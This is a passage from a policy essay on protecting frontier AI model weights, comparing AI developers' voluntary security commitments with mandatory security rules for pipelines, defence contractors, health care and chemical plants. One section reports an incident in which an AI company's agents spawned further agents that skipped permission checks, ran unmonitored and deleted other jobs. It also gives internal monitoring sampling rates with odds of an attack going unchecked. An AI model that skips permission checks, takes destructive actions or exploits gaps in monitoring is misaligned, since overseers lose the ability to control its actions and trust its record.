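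| Replace the rare specialists needed to develop new types | At least ASL-3, covering more kinds of misuse | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Sabotage important work in an organization that relies on it | Describe the risk and the monitoring in regular reports | A strong argument that it will not, probably supported in time by restricted access and code review |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as AI | Ambitious security research and central logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

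Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the last column unilaterally. It can therefore build a model that it thinks needs SL4 security and protect it only at ASL-3 without breaking its commitments.

SL4 may also be too low for the purpose. In the last row, Anthropic wants developers to show that theft would not help even attackers backed by top-tier states. But SL4 is meant to stop only those states' standard operations, and stealing a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious candidate for a top-priority operation.

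Anthropic explains the split as a collective action problem. It argues that if it stopped work to improve its protections while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace. This is a competitor's account of the race that supporters of a legal duty describe. The argument suits a company that wants to keep going, though it could still be right.

The policy retains some commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will match them, delaying development if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a much better protection at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will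 make a "significant effort" to catch up but will not necessarily delay development.

The second promise requires good information about other companies' security, which those companies have reasons to keep secret. A regulator that received security reports from all of them could check whether the condition held without publishing the details. Mandatory reporting could therefore make a voluntary promise easier to keep.

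Anthropic has also narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 covers. Until May 2025, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and everyone compromised by a state. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards generally, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also said that relatively few employees could steal a model.

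The comparison with jailbreaks is partly reasonable, but a single employee who stole the weights could post them online. Many people would then have the model, and Anthropic could not fix the problem by improving its filters. The small number of possible thieves makes such a leak less likely but does not reduce the harm it would cause.

### Who checks the promises

Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months, called a Risk Report, that describes its security measures and discusses how effective they are. Its own experts write the report, and its chief executive and a designated member of staff decide whether the assessment is adequate. An outside organization must review the full report only if it covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has made significant redactions.

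Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers over the company, has also been able to request a review. It did not request one for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the commentator thezvi. Anthropic also commissions a check about once a year on whether it followed its main procedures, but the check does not cover whether the results were good enough.

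The rules for choosing Anthropic's reviewers are fairly strict about independence. A reviewing organization cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic will not restrict its criticism except to protect confidential information. But the required expertise is in testing models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and someone with that expertise may know little about how to break into a data centre.

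Outside reviewers can nevertheless be blunt. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and concluded that the survey results Anthropic cited gave "little evidence about the level of overall risk". Officials and customers would learn much more from an equally frank review of weight security than from a statement that Anthropic had followed its procedures.

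In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI welcomed the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It preferred honesty about Anthropic's limits to promises the company would not keep. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's policy is voluntary, but the company thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. National regulation is one form this could take. One of the industry's leading companies therefore doubts that leaving developers to manage their own security is the best approach, though opponents of a mandate can still say that developers are managing it.

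### How close the companies are to SL3

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Two unnamed sources are weak evidence for a grade that might depend on a few missing controls.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, supported the claim on the record. Gupta quotes her as saying the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what they need to defend against a state such as China.

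A company at SL3 should be able to stop a crime syndicate, while a company just below SL3 might stop most such groups but still have a gap that one of them could use. The report's finding that the companies could not withstand China is less surprising, and less worrying, than the possibility that they might not withstand a well-funded criminal gang. Whether they could depends on details that the grade does not provide.

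If the grade is roughly right, OpenAI and Anthropic have also made progress. They have apparently gone well beyond the SL1 security that RAND assumed for a typical target in 2024, without any American law requiring them to.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the limits of the company's own security. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, the ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop either of these last two groups, but it has much less evidence about its competitors' security than about its own.

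This scope is consistent with the *Financial Times* account. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates at SL3, so a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3 because it lacks protection against insiders whom ASL-3 was not designed to stop.

Anthropic's report lists ten controls on its weights. For example, two people must approve access, and staff with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Computers run only approved programs, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy a large file quickly. Other controls restrict access to sensitive systems by device and location, and a central system monitors for unusual activity.

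These controls are sensible ways to stop an outsider with a stolen password, but they are weaker against two employees who work together or someone who can change the approval system. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and did not identify the six controls. This protects it from attackers who might read the report. However, customers cannot tell whether a caveat concerns a minor exception or a server that holds a full copy of the weights, though an auditor or regulator with the unredacted text could.

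The public learned about Anthropic's limits because the company disclosed them, and about the SL3 grades because someone talked to a newspaper. Some kind of assessment already existed in both cases, so a duty to assess would have added little, although it might matter more for a less careful company. A duty to report would have given officials both companies' results on the same scale, without a leak.

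### The record of theft

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one leak, and arguably a second, but a leak is not necessarily a theft, since someone who received the weights legitimately can leak them. No theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed in the following year either, though the companies have had several other security failures.

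In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had uploaded confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account, though he did not steal model weights. The uploads began in 2022, and Google did not discover most of them until late 2023.

Outsiders have also obtained access to Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two of them. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but it heard through an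 outside tip in April 2026.

A different incident involved Anthropic's own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents that skipped permission checks, and no monitoring system covered any of them. One agent deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own, but no monitoring record exists to confirm this.

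People noticed the agents because the jobs disappeared. If an agent had copied a file instead, everything would have kept working, and the company might not have investigated. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. Its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive computers.

Anthropic also monitors only a sample of some internal activity. According to ai.rud.is, one system checks 25 percent of the important actions that agents take through common coding tools, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which models appear to use tools. Suppose an attack required 100 suspicious actions in that second group, and the system sampled each one independently. The chance that it would check at least one is:

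1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18%

At a sampling rate of 25 percent, the monitoring would almost certainly check at least one. Anthropic designed this monitoring mainly to catch misbehaving models, and a thief would also have to get past the ten controls on the weights. But because the sampling rate is low, a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A theft becomes public only if someone discovers and reveals it. A developer may not notice that a file has been copied. If it does, it may keep quiet to protect its reputation or avoid helping other attackers, and California and New York would rarely require it to report the theft. An intelligence service that stole a model would also have good reason to hide the theft.

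A simple calculation shows how much silence should reassure people. Suppose that, before looking at the public record, someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a thief has taken a leading model. If a theft happened, assume a 50 percent chance that the developer discovered it, and a 50 percent chance that the public then found out. Only a quarter of thefts would become public. After seeing no reports, the person should still think the chance of a theft is:

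(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16%

If 90 percent of thefts became public, the same absence of known thefts would reduce the estimate to about 2 percent. All these inputs are assumptions, but the calculation shows that this absence is informative only if developers usually detect and disclose thefts.

The absence of reported thefts is also not evidence that weights have already been stolen. There would be no reports if a theft had stayed secret or if nobody had managed to steal anything. Arnold's claim that Chinese intelligence probably has access to model weights therefore needs separate evidence, such as an intelligence report or a foreign model that behaved suspiciously like an unreleased American one.

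If developers had to tell a regulator about every theft they discovered, the public would have some reason to be reassured when the regulator said that none had been reported. Some thefts could still go undiscovered, so the regulator's statement would be more reassuring if someone had also tested how well developers can detect them.

### Growing effort and a growing threat

Developers do tighten security when their business is threatened. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* relays a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI sped up its security improvements after DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy its work. OpenAI moved important technology onto offline computers, introduced fingerprint scans and required permission for outside internet connections. Staff could discuss its o1 model in shared offices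 only with approved colleagues who knew about the project.

Fingerprint scans would not stop a rival from collecting a chatbot's answers. But the episode supports the view that commercial losses, or the fear of them, can lead developers to improve security without a law. It also shows that this incentive can come late, because OpenAI was reacting to a competitor that had already released its model.

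Companies have since prepared more directly for spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta keeps its most advanced AI team in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

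Anthropic's recruitment suggests that it takes the threat from insiders seriously, even though ASL-3 excludes the most sophisticated ones. In a filing before its stock market listing in November 2026, it warned investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their main risks, so a legal duty produced some information about security here. But the duty exists to protect investors, and a company can meet it without describing how well it screens applicants.

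Meanwhile, the threat is growing. Anthropic expects more people to want to steal its weights as better customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to use or copy its models without permission. Anthropic also keeps adding computers at different providers, some with less mature security than others.

AI may also be helping weaker attackers catch up with stronger ones. Anthropic (2026) reviewed hacking cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and concluded that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If that is even partly true, RAND's attacker classes will need revision, because they depend on how many people and how much money an operation requires. A company that continued to meet RAND's 2024 definition of SL3 could become less secure.

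The possible harm from a theft is increasing too. In December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that discoveries by leading AI companies threatened widely used encryption, although it and other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. A thief who stole only the weights would not have the written discoveries, but if the model had helped make them, it might be able to reproduce them.

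Experts cited in a Taiwanese report on the *Financial Times* findings, 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, blame weak security on cost, competition and the government's limited involvement. The first two support a legal duty. The third supports voluntary help at least as well as it supports a legal duty. Rosen wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

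The companies' progress so far resembles what the earlier model of security spending predicts. They have paid for defences that roughly match the danger to their own business, but not for the much more expensive ones that would protect everyone else from a state. This does not prove that weak incentives are the cause, because some of the hardware needed for SL4 and SL5 is not ready, and even a developer with perfect incentives would have to wait for it.

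SL3 is a fairer test because RAND estimates that a developer that started when the list of SL3 controls came out should finish by August 2027. If the leading companies are still below SL3 in late 2027, technical limits are unlikely to be the reason.

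## What happened when pipeline security became mandatory

American pipeline companies have gone from voluntary to mandatory security assessments, a change that AI developers might also face. Until 2021, the government advised the companies on security and visited those that agreed, but left them to fix any weaknesses themselves. Then a criminal group attacked the operator of a major fuel pipeline, and the pipeline shut down for a week. Within three weeks of the attack, the government had made security assessments mandatory. The same agency ran both systems, so the case offers some evidence of what a legal duty does and doesn't change.

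### The voluntary years

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. A 2007 law let it write binding rules for pipelines if it thought them appropriate, but it relied on voluntary guidelines, which it issued in 2011 and revised in March 2018. In them, TSA advised companies to write a security plan, identify their critical facilities, protect the computers that control the pipeline, and study the weaknesses of each critical facility at least every three years.

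The fullest public account of how this worked is *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. TSA examined a company's policies and procedures in a corporate security review and visited individual sites in a critical facility review. The United States has more than 3,000 pipeline operators, but the 100 most critical systems carry about 85 percent of the energy, and TSA could cover all 100 with 46 corporate reviews.

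Companies could refuse either kind of review, but TSA officials said none ever had. All ten operators GAO interviewed said they had adopted the parts of the guidelines they thought applied to them. Five called the guidelines generally or somewhat effective. One admitted that it did not assess its sites every three years because it lacked staff. The ten operators are not a representative sample, and companies have some reason to sound diligent when talking to federal auditors. Still, outright refusal does not seem to have been the main problem.

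### Who decided what was critical

TSA inspected only the sites that operators had listed as critical, and GAO found that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 systems had listed none. Data were missing for another ten, so the share was about 38 percent of the 90 systems with data. Operators that listed no critical sites had no site inspections, and the advice to assess each critical facility every three years did not apply to them.

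TSA officials defended the arrangement because they thought operators were best placed to judge. They said that companies that listed no critical facilities had reported enough spare capacity to keep running without any one site. They had also questioned these companies closely. That explanation may be right for some networks, but three of the ten operators told GAO that some companies reported no critical facilities and might be taking advantage of vague criteria. One criterion was whether losing a site could cause "mass casualties or significant health effects", which an operator could read as a specific number of people or as enough patients to overwhelm the local health department. Another operator found the criteria so unclear that it wrote its own, and then identified two more critical sites.

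The lists also influenced which companies TSA visited first. TSA ranked the 100 systems by risk, and the number of critical facilities was part of the score. An operator that listed too few could escape site inspections and possibly receive a lower risk ranking.

The ranking had other faults. TSA had last calculated it in 2014, using 2010 figures for how much each pipeline carried. TSA gave every system the same threat score and left past attacks out of the calculation, although it had a field for recording them. The ranking also did not measure how vulnerable a pipeline was to a cyberattack.

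TSA also had too few people. Its pipeline branch had 14 staff in fiscal 2013, one in 2014 and six from 2015 to 2018. It completed no corporate reviews in fiscal 2014, which officials blamed on travel restrictions and a reorganization. By 2018 it was completing 23 in ten months, fast enough to reach every company every two years. But six of the ten operators and three of five trade associations thought a lack of cybersecurity expertise might limit what the reviewers could assess. For five years, TSA had also not tracked whether companies acted on its recommendations after corporate reviews, so it could not tell whether the reviews improved security.

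Only some of these problems arose because the programme was voluntary. A law could have forced every operator to apply the same definition of a critical site and act on what reviewers found, but the programme would still have had too few reviewers and an outdated ranking.

The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent, accepted all ten recommendations from GAO's 2018 audit. According to GAO, TSA had taken the necessary steps on seven before May 2021, including clarifying its definitions of a critical facility in December 2020. The voluntary programme was therefore stronger when it faced its biggest test that May than the audit suggests.

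### The Colonial Pipeline attack

On 8 May 2021, the Colonial Pipeline Company announced that it had halted its pipelines because of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024) attributes the attack to DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia. The shutdown affected 5,500 miles of pipeline for a week and disrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast. The government declared a regional emergency. Drivers queued at petrol stations, and news agencies reported people filling bags with fuel.

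TSA attributes the disruption to steps taken to protect the systems that physically run the pipeline, so the attackers did not have to control a pump or valve to stop the fuel. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee in June 2021 that the attackers got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password.

The attack was much simpler than the state operations that dominate discussion of model weights. DarkSide would fall in RAND's class of crime syndicates, but requiring a second proof of identity at login is an ordinary precaution well below SL3. An assessment that listed every route into Colonial's network would have had a fair chance of finding the account, and closing it would have cost almost nothing.

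Colonial had not yet undergone TSA's voluntary review of its cyber defences. When members of a House committee asked why, Blount said that the pandemic and a planned office move had delayed it and that it was due in July. Because a company that postponed its review had not refused it, TSA could report full cooperation while that company remained unreviewed. A mandatory review would have had a deadline, but it might still have missed the account, since a reviewer who studies a network's design can overlook one forgotten login.

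### From assessment to required measures

TSA issued the first directive under its existing power to make emergency security orders without asking for public comment. The directive took effect on 28 May 2021, 20 days after Colonial's announcement, and applied to pipelines that TSA had designated as critical. Each operator had to name a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour, and report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 12 hours. Operators also had 30 days to compare their practices with TSA's guidelines, identify the gaps, plan how and when to close them, and send the results to both agencies.

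The first directive thus created a duty to assess and a duty to report, but did not set a level of security. TSA's *Security Directive SD Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) required operators to report events including unauthorized access to a system and the discovery of malicious software. This duty was much broader than California's duty to report stolen weights.

The directive also gave officials information much faster than the old reviews had. At 23 corporate reviews a year, TSA would have needed two years to cover the companies behind the top 100 systems. The directive required every covered operator to submit an assessment within a month. But the companies assessed themselves, so officials lost an outsider's judgment.

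In its commentary *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*, the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth argued that the 12-hour reporting limit would take security staff away from dealing with the incident, and that the 30-day deadline might be too short for a thorough search for gaps. TSA later extended the reporting limit to 24 hours. The second objection matters more for judging the assessments, because a company with a month to study a large network will probably write down mostly what it already knows.

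The guidelines were also a poor standard because, as GAO noted in July 2021, they left out key measures for reducing cyber risk. A company could follow them fully, report no gaps, and still be open to attack. The usefulness of a required assessment depends on the standard companies must assess themselves against, which is a good reason for an AI law to refer to something like RAND's list of SL3 controls rather than to whatever guidance happens to exist.

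TSA announced a second directive on 20 July, about three weeks after the self-assessments were due (*DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements for critical pipeline owners and operators*, 2021). The directive required operators to adopt specific protections against ransomware, prepare a contingency and recovery plan, and review the design of their networks every year. The self-assessments may have influenced it, or TSA may have decided that ransomware was too urgent to wait for them.

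The second directive caused trouble because it was largely prescriptive. A fixed rule about updates or passwords may suit office computers but not the equipment that controls valves and pumps, because operators cannot restart some of that equipment without interrupting the flow. In July 2022, after what it called extensive input from industry, TSA (2022) replaced the directive with a version focused on performance-based measures. Operators could now choose how to achieve the required results, but they had to describe their methods in a plan for TSA to approve and set up a programme to test whether the plan worked.

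*TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a guide from the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, lists the first parts of such a plan. The operator identifies its critical computer systems, separates its networks so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach another, controls who has access, and monitors for attacks. Much of this would also help protect model weights.

The operator still makes the first judgment about which systems are critical, as it did under the guidelines. But TSA now has to approve the plan that contains this judgment, and TSA decides which companies the directive covers. TSA later proposed a rule that would require every covered pipeline operator to have a plan for responding to cyber incidents, so an operator could no longer avoid all its duties by identifying no critical systems.

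Flexible rules also create more work for the regulator. An official can use a checklist to check compliance with a fixed rule, but has to understand a company's network to judge whether an alternative works as well. TSA was poorly prepared to make these judgments. According to GAO, a workforce study that TSA completed in May 2021, the month of the attack, found that the agency lacked qualified cybersecurity staff and needed 41 percent more people for its pipeline work.

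The testing requirements grew stricter when TSA (2023) required operators to assess all their security measures over each three-year period. This schedule may be reasonable for equipment that stays in place for decades, but an AI developer can replace its main model and many of the servers that hold it several times in three years. A measure that passed its test at the start of the period might be protecting a different system by the end.

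### A permanent rule that has not arrived

Emergency directives expire after about a year, so TSA has had to keep renewing them. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule for pipelines, railways and buses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) estimates that the rule would cover 293 operators, 115 of them in the pipeline industry.

The rule would require pipeline operators to compare their whole company's security with a target every year. They would need a regulator-approved plan for reaching the target and a separate plan for testing their defences, with a yearly report on the results. They could use outside assessors, provided the assessors were independent.

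| Stage | Duty to assess | Duty to report | Set level of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, 2011 to 2021 | None, but TSA advised regular assessments of critical sites | None | None |
| First directive, May 2021 | Self-assessment within 30 days | Results of the assessment; cyber incidents within 12 hours, later 24 | None, but operators had to plan repairs |
| Second directive, July 2021 | Yearly review of network design | Incident reports continued under the first directive | Mainly prescriptive |
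| Rewritten second directive, July 2022 | Programme of testing and audits | Plan to TSA for approval | Mainly performance-based |
| Proposed rule, November 2024 | Yearly evaluation and testing | Yearly report; cyber incidents within 24 hours | Performance-based, through an approved plan |

TSA took less than three weeks to impose emergency duties in its first directive, but the permanent rule has taken much longer. As of June 2026, more than five years after the Colonial attack and 19 months after proposing the rule, TSA had not finalized it. The Congressional Research Service thinks that President Trump's orders to reduce the burden of regulation could delay the rule further and narrow what it covers.

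The delay supports the argument that regulation is slow, but operators have still had duties in the meantime. TSA has issued more than 20 cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways since 2021, counting revisions and renewals. TSA can correct mistakes each time it renews a directive. This flexibility also makes planning harder, because a company considering a ten-year investment in security cannot be sure what the rules will require next year.

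The expected costs are moderate. TSA estimates that the permanent rule would cost all the industries it covers a total of $2.14 billion over ten years, an average of about $730,000 per operator per year. Costs would vary widely between operators, since the bus companies' duties would mostly be limited to reporting incidents. Paperwork is a smaller burden. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* cites TSA's estimate that 100 respondents will spend 80,231 hours a year providing information under its pipeline programme, or about 800 hours each, which is less than half of one employee's working year.

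Overlapping rules could add to these costs. A pipeline company with a port terminal might eventually have to report the same cyberattack under three federal rules. The Coast Guard requires a report "without delay", TSA's proposed rule would allow 24 hours, and another proposed rule would allow 72. The rules also define a reportable incident differently. AI developers face a small version of this problem, since California and New York set different deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents.

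### Why the duties stop at cyberattacks

Pipelines are easy to attack physically, and people have done so. In October 2016, environmental activists forced five crude oil pipelines in four states to shut down. Yet the requirements TSA imposed in 2021 dealt almost entirely with cybersecurity.

Under the first directive, operators had to report malicious software on an office computer even if it did no damage, but reporting was usually voluntary if someone tampered with a valve by hand. TSA (2021) describes a voluntary reporting scheme for any type of security incident, which continued alongside the new cyber duties. According to JD Supra's *Mandatory Homeland Security Cybersecurity Directive*, operators did have to report physical attacks on their network infrastructure, so they might have had to report a cut data cable but not a damaged pump.

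This is probably in large part because TSA was responding to a cyberattack with emergency powers, which are for threats that need an immediate order. Other laws also covered some physical risks. Maritime law, for example, already required pipeline operators with port facilities to assess their vulnerabilities and write security plans. But these duties depended on a site's location, so an inland pumping station could lack equivalent protection even if it was just as important as a coastal terminal.

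The proposed rule would narrow the gap slightly. Pipeline operators would have to appoint a physical security coordinator and report significant physical security concerns, as TSA already requires of some other transport companies. Neither duty would require an operator to study how someone could damage its pipeline, though the voluntary guidelines had recommended such studies for critical sites.

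TSA also asked for comments on whether it should vet pipeline workers in sensitive jobs, but did not propose to do so. Its proposal would give companies detailed duties to control access to their computers, without settling whether the government would check the people who have legitimate access.

An AI law written after a famous theft could have the same weakness. If hackers stole a model over the internet, legislators might write careful rules for networks but overlook a contractor copying the weights to a portable drive, or an attack on a data centre's power supply. They could reduce this risk by basing the duty on what needs protecting, and requiring developers to assess every way someone could copy, alter or destroy the weights. That would cover bribed employees as well as hackers.

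### Did the mandate make pipelines safer?

There is good evidence that the directives changed what companies had to do, but much less evidence on whether they prevented attacks. The Congressional Research Service says that TSA did not track how many companies adopted its voluntary guidelines, so there is no solid baseline for comparison. TSA also withholds individual assessments from the public as sensitive security information. This protects companies from attackers, but it prevents anyone outside the government from counting the weaknesses that the first round of assessments revealed or checking how many the companies fixed.

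Sherman (2024), in *Surface Transportation*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that TSA's directives did not match leading practices for preventing ransomware, the kind of attack that had prompted the directives. GAO had also asked the Department of Homeland Security to find out how widely transport companies had adopted those practices. By November 2024, three and a half years after the Colonial attack, the department had not done so.

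Sherman also described Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies warned that the group had broken into computer systems in transport, energy and other industries to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict. Rules written to stop criminals may therefore not be enough against a patient state, but the warning does not show that the pipeline directives failed, because it covered many companies to which they did not apply.

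A period without another major shutdown would not settle the question. Suppose that cyberattacks like the one on Colonial would normally happen once every ten years on average. Even if the directives had no effect at all, the chance of five years without one would be:

e^(−5/10) ≈ 61%

Any improvement would also be hard to attribute to the directives, because every pipeline executive saw what happened to Colonial, and many would have checked their old remote-access accounts without an order from TSA. The directives probably mattered most for companies that would otherwise have done nothing, or started and then lost interest. This benefit seems plausible, but the public evidence does not measure it.

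The case that the mandate improved officials' information is stronger than the case that it improved pipeline security. Under the voluntary system, a company could postpone a review, leave its critical sites off the list or ignore a recommendation, and TSA might not notice. The directives set a deadline for each company and gave officials a report from it, but officials still needed enough staff and expertise to use those reports.

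### How far AI developers resemble pipeline operators

In both industries, much of the harm from a security failure falls on outsiders. Drivers who could not buy fuel had no say in how Colonial protected its remote-access accounts. In both, a company's own staff also know the systems far better than any official does, so a regulator has to rely on them for much of its information.

Frontier developers should be easier to supervise in one respect, because there are so few of them. TSA's six pipeline officials had 46 corporate reviews to do, or almost eight each. With eight developers to cover, the same number of officials would have one or two each. But AI inspectors would need rarer skills, and AI companies could offer them much higher salaries. A new AI security agency might find it as hard as TSA did to recruit people with the right expertise.

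The economics are less similar, because a pipeline in Georgia does not compete with one in China, and its owner does not lose a technological lead by spending three months on security. The pipeline case is therefore weak evidence about whether a mandate would slow American developers relative to foreign rivals. It does suggest that the cost of assessment and reporting alone need not be large. If a developer's paperwork took 800 hours a year, as TSA estimates for pipelines, the labor cost would be trivial compared with the cost of training a model.

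The threats differ as well. The directives aim mainly to keep fuel flowing, so they emphasise separating networks and recovering quickly. A developer needs those defences against sabotage, but a recovery plan doesn't help once a thief has copied the weights.

That makes it riskier to wait for an attack before introducing a duty. TSA could have written binding pipeline rules at any time after 2007, but did not impose cybersecurity duties until fuel ran short 14 years later. It was then able to act in under three weeks because Congress had already given it the power. Under SAFE-AI, by contrast, Congress would first have to pass a law and set up a new regulator, and the stolen model could be in use in the meantime.

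There might also be no obvious moment to act, because a theft of weights could go unnoticed. The pipeline shutdown was obvious because Colonial stopped delivering fuel to the East Coast. Legislators who wanted the option of a quick response could give an agency emergency powers in advance and require developers to report any unauthorized access to weights, so that officials might find out about it.

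## What chemical, nuclear, electricity and defence rules show

Several other American industries have had binding security rules for longer than pipelines have. Mitch and colleagues compared the rules for chemical plants, nuclear power, electricity, government contractors, health records and payment cards. They had too little public data to tell which rules produce the best security. The evidence is better on whether companies follow security rules when nobody checks, and on which kinds of checks work.

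| Industry | What companies must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants, 2007 to 2023 | Assess weaknesses, then follow a security plan that meets 18 performance standards | Government inspectors |
| Nuclear power | Meet the security conditions of an operating licence | Government inspectors, partly through mock attacks |
| Electricity | Follow standards that an industry body writes and the government approves | The industry body, under federal supervision |
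| Defence contractors | Apply a set list of cybersecurity controls | At first the company; now outside assessors for many contracts |
| Health care | Assess the risks to patients' records and protect them | Mostly the company, with occasional government audits |
| Payment cards | Meet 12 requirements set by an industry council | Outside assessors and automated scans |

### When companies grade themselves

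Defense Department contracts require companies to protect the sensitive but unclassified information that the department shares with them. At first, the department let contractors confirm their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of them and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. Some had no multifactor authentication, the second proof of identity that Colonial Pipeline's old account also lacked, and some handled known software flaws poorly.

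The problem was that nobody had checked whether these contractors met the level of security already required of them. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment to stay eligible for contracts.

Health care is closer to the case of a company that must assess its own risks. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers hospitals, doctors, insurers and related businesses. In the law's early years, the Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on their self-assessments and rarely audited them formally without a complaint or a reported breach. When the department began auditing a sample on its own initiative, it found widespread non-compliance, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

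Both cases are good evidence that officials should not rely on a company's signature alone. They are weaker evidence about how much outside audits improve security, because nobody compared audited companies with similar ones that kept grading themselves. Many health providers and defence suppliers are small and have no security specialists. A frontier developer is less likely to fail for lack of skill, but it may have stronger reasons to grade itself generously.

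A simple example shows how little a signature may be worth. Suppose 60 percent of companies meet a standard. All of them sign a statement that they do, and so do 80 percent of the rest, some dishonestly and some because they have not looked very hard. The chance that a company that signs really meets the standard is:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 65%

Officials have learned very little from the signatures, because they already knew there was a 60 percent chance that a company met the standard. If an outside auditor passed every company that met the standard but only 20 percent of the others, a pass would raise that chance to about 88 percent.

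### Outside checks that miss things

An auditor who passed 80 percent of the failing companies would be no more informative than self-attestation, and would cost more. Something like this has happened with payment cards. The card industry's own security scheme uses automated scanners to search companies' networks for known weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues cite researchers who tested the scanners and found that some did not consistently detect known flaws. As a result, some companies received certificates despite serious unfixed weaknesses.

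A company that chooses its own scanner has little reason to pick the strictest one. Illinois may face a similar problem from 2028, when large AI developers will have to hire their own auditors. A regulator could assign auditors instead, or test them the way the researchers tested the scanners, by planting known flaws in a practice system and recording who found them.

Even a competent auditor can miss serious risks if the audit is too narrow. In 2024 the US health department's inspector general found that the department's HIPAA audits were too narrow to judge how well organizations protected electronic records. Similarly, an AI developer could pass an audit that checked passwords and access lists but ignored suppliers and bribery, even while a contractor was selling access to its model weights.

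Thorough checks can also take too long. FedRAMP struggled to keep up with the number of cloud companies applying for approval, and some federal agencies used uncertified services rather than wait. If AI assessments were slow, officials would face similar pressure to make exceptions, particularly if an agency badly wanted a new model.

In many of these schemes, auditors also advise companies on how to fix the weaknesses they find. This can speed up repairs, and a company may be more open with an auditor who is there to help. But an auditor who helped write a security plan may be reluctant to fail it later. Using different people to advise and to audit would reduce this conflict, though it would require more experts.

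### How the chemical rules worked

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which the Department of Homeland Security introduced in 2007, are the fullest example of a duty to assess in these industries. They had to cover both sabotage and theft, as rules for model weights would, because the government worried that terrorists might attack a plant and release its chemicals, or steal the chemicals to make weapons.

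Companies first told the government if they held more than a set amount of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals. Officials used this information to identify high-risk sites and place each in one of four tiers. According to GAO's September 2026 report *Chemical Security*, about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities counted as high-risk in 2023. The other 93 percent did not have to meet the security standards.

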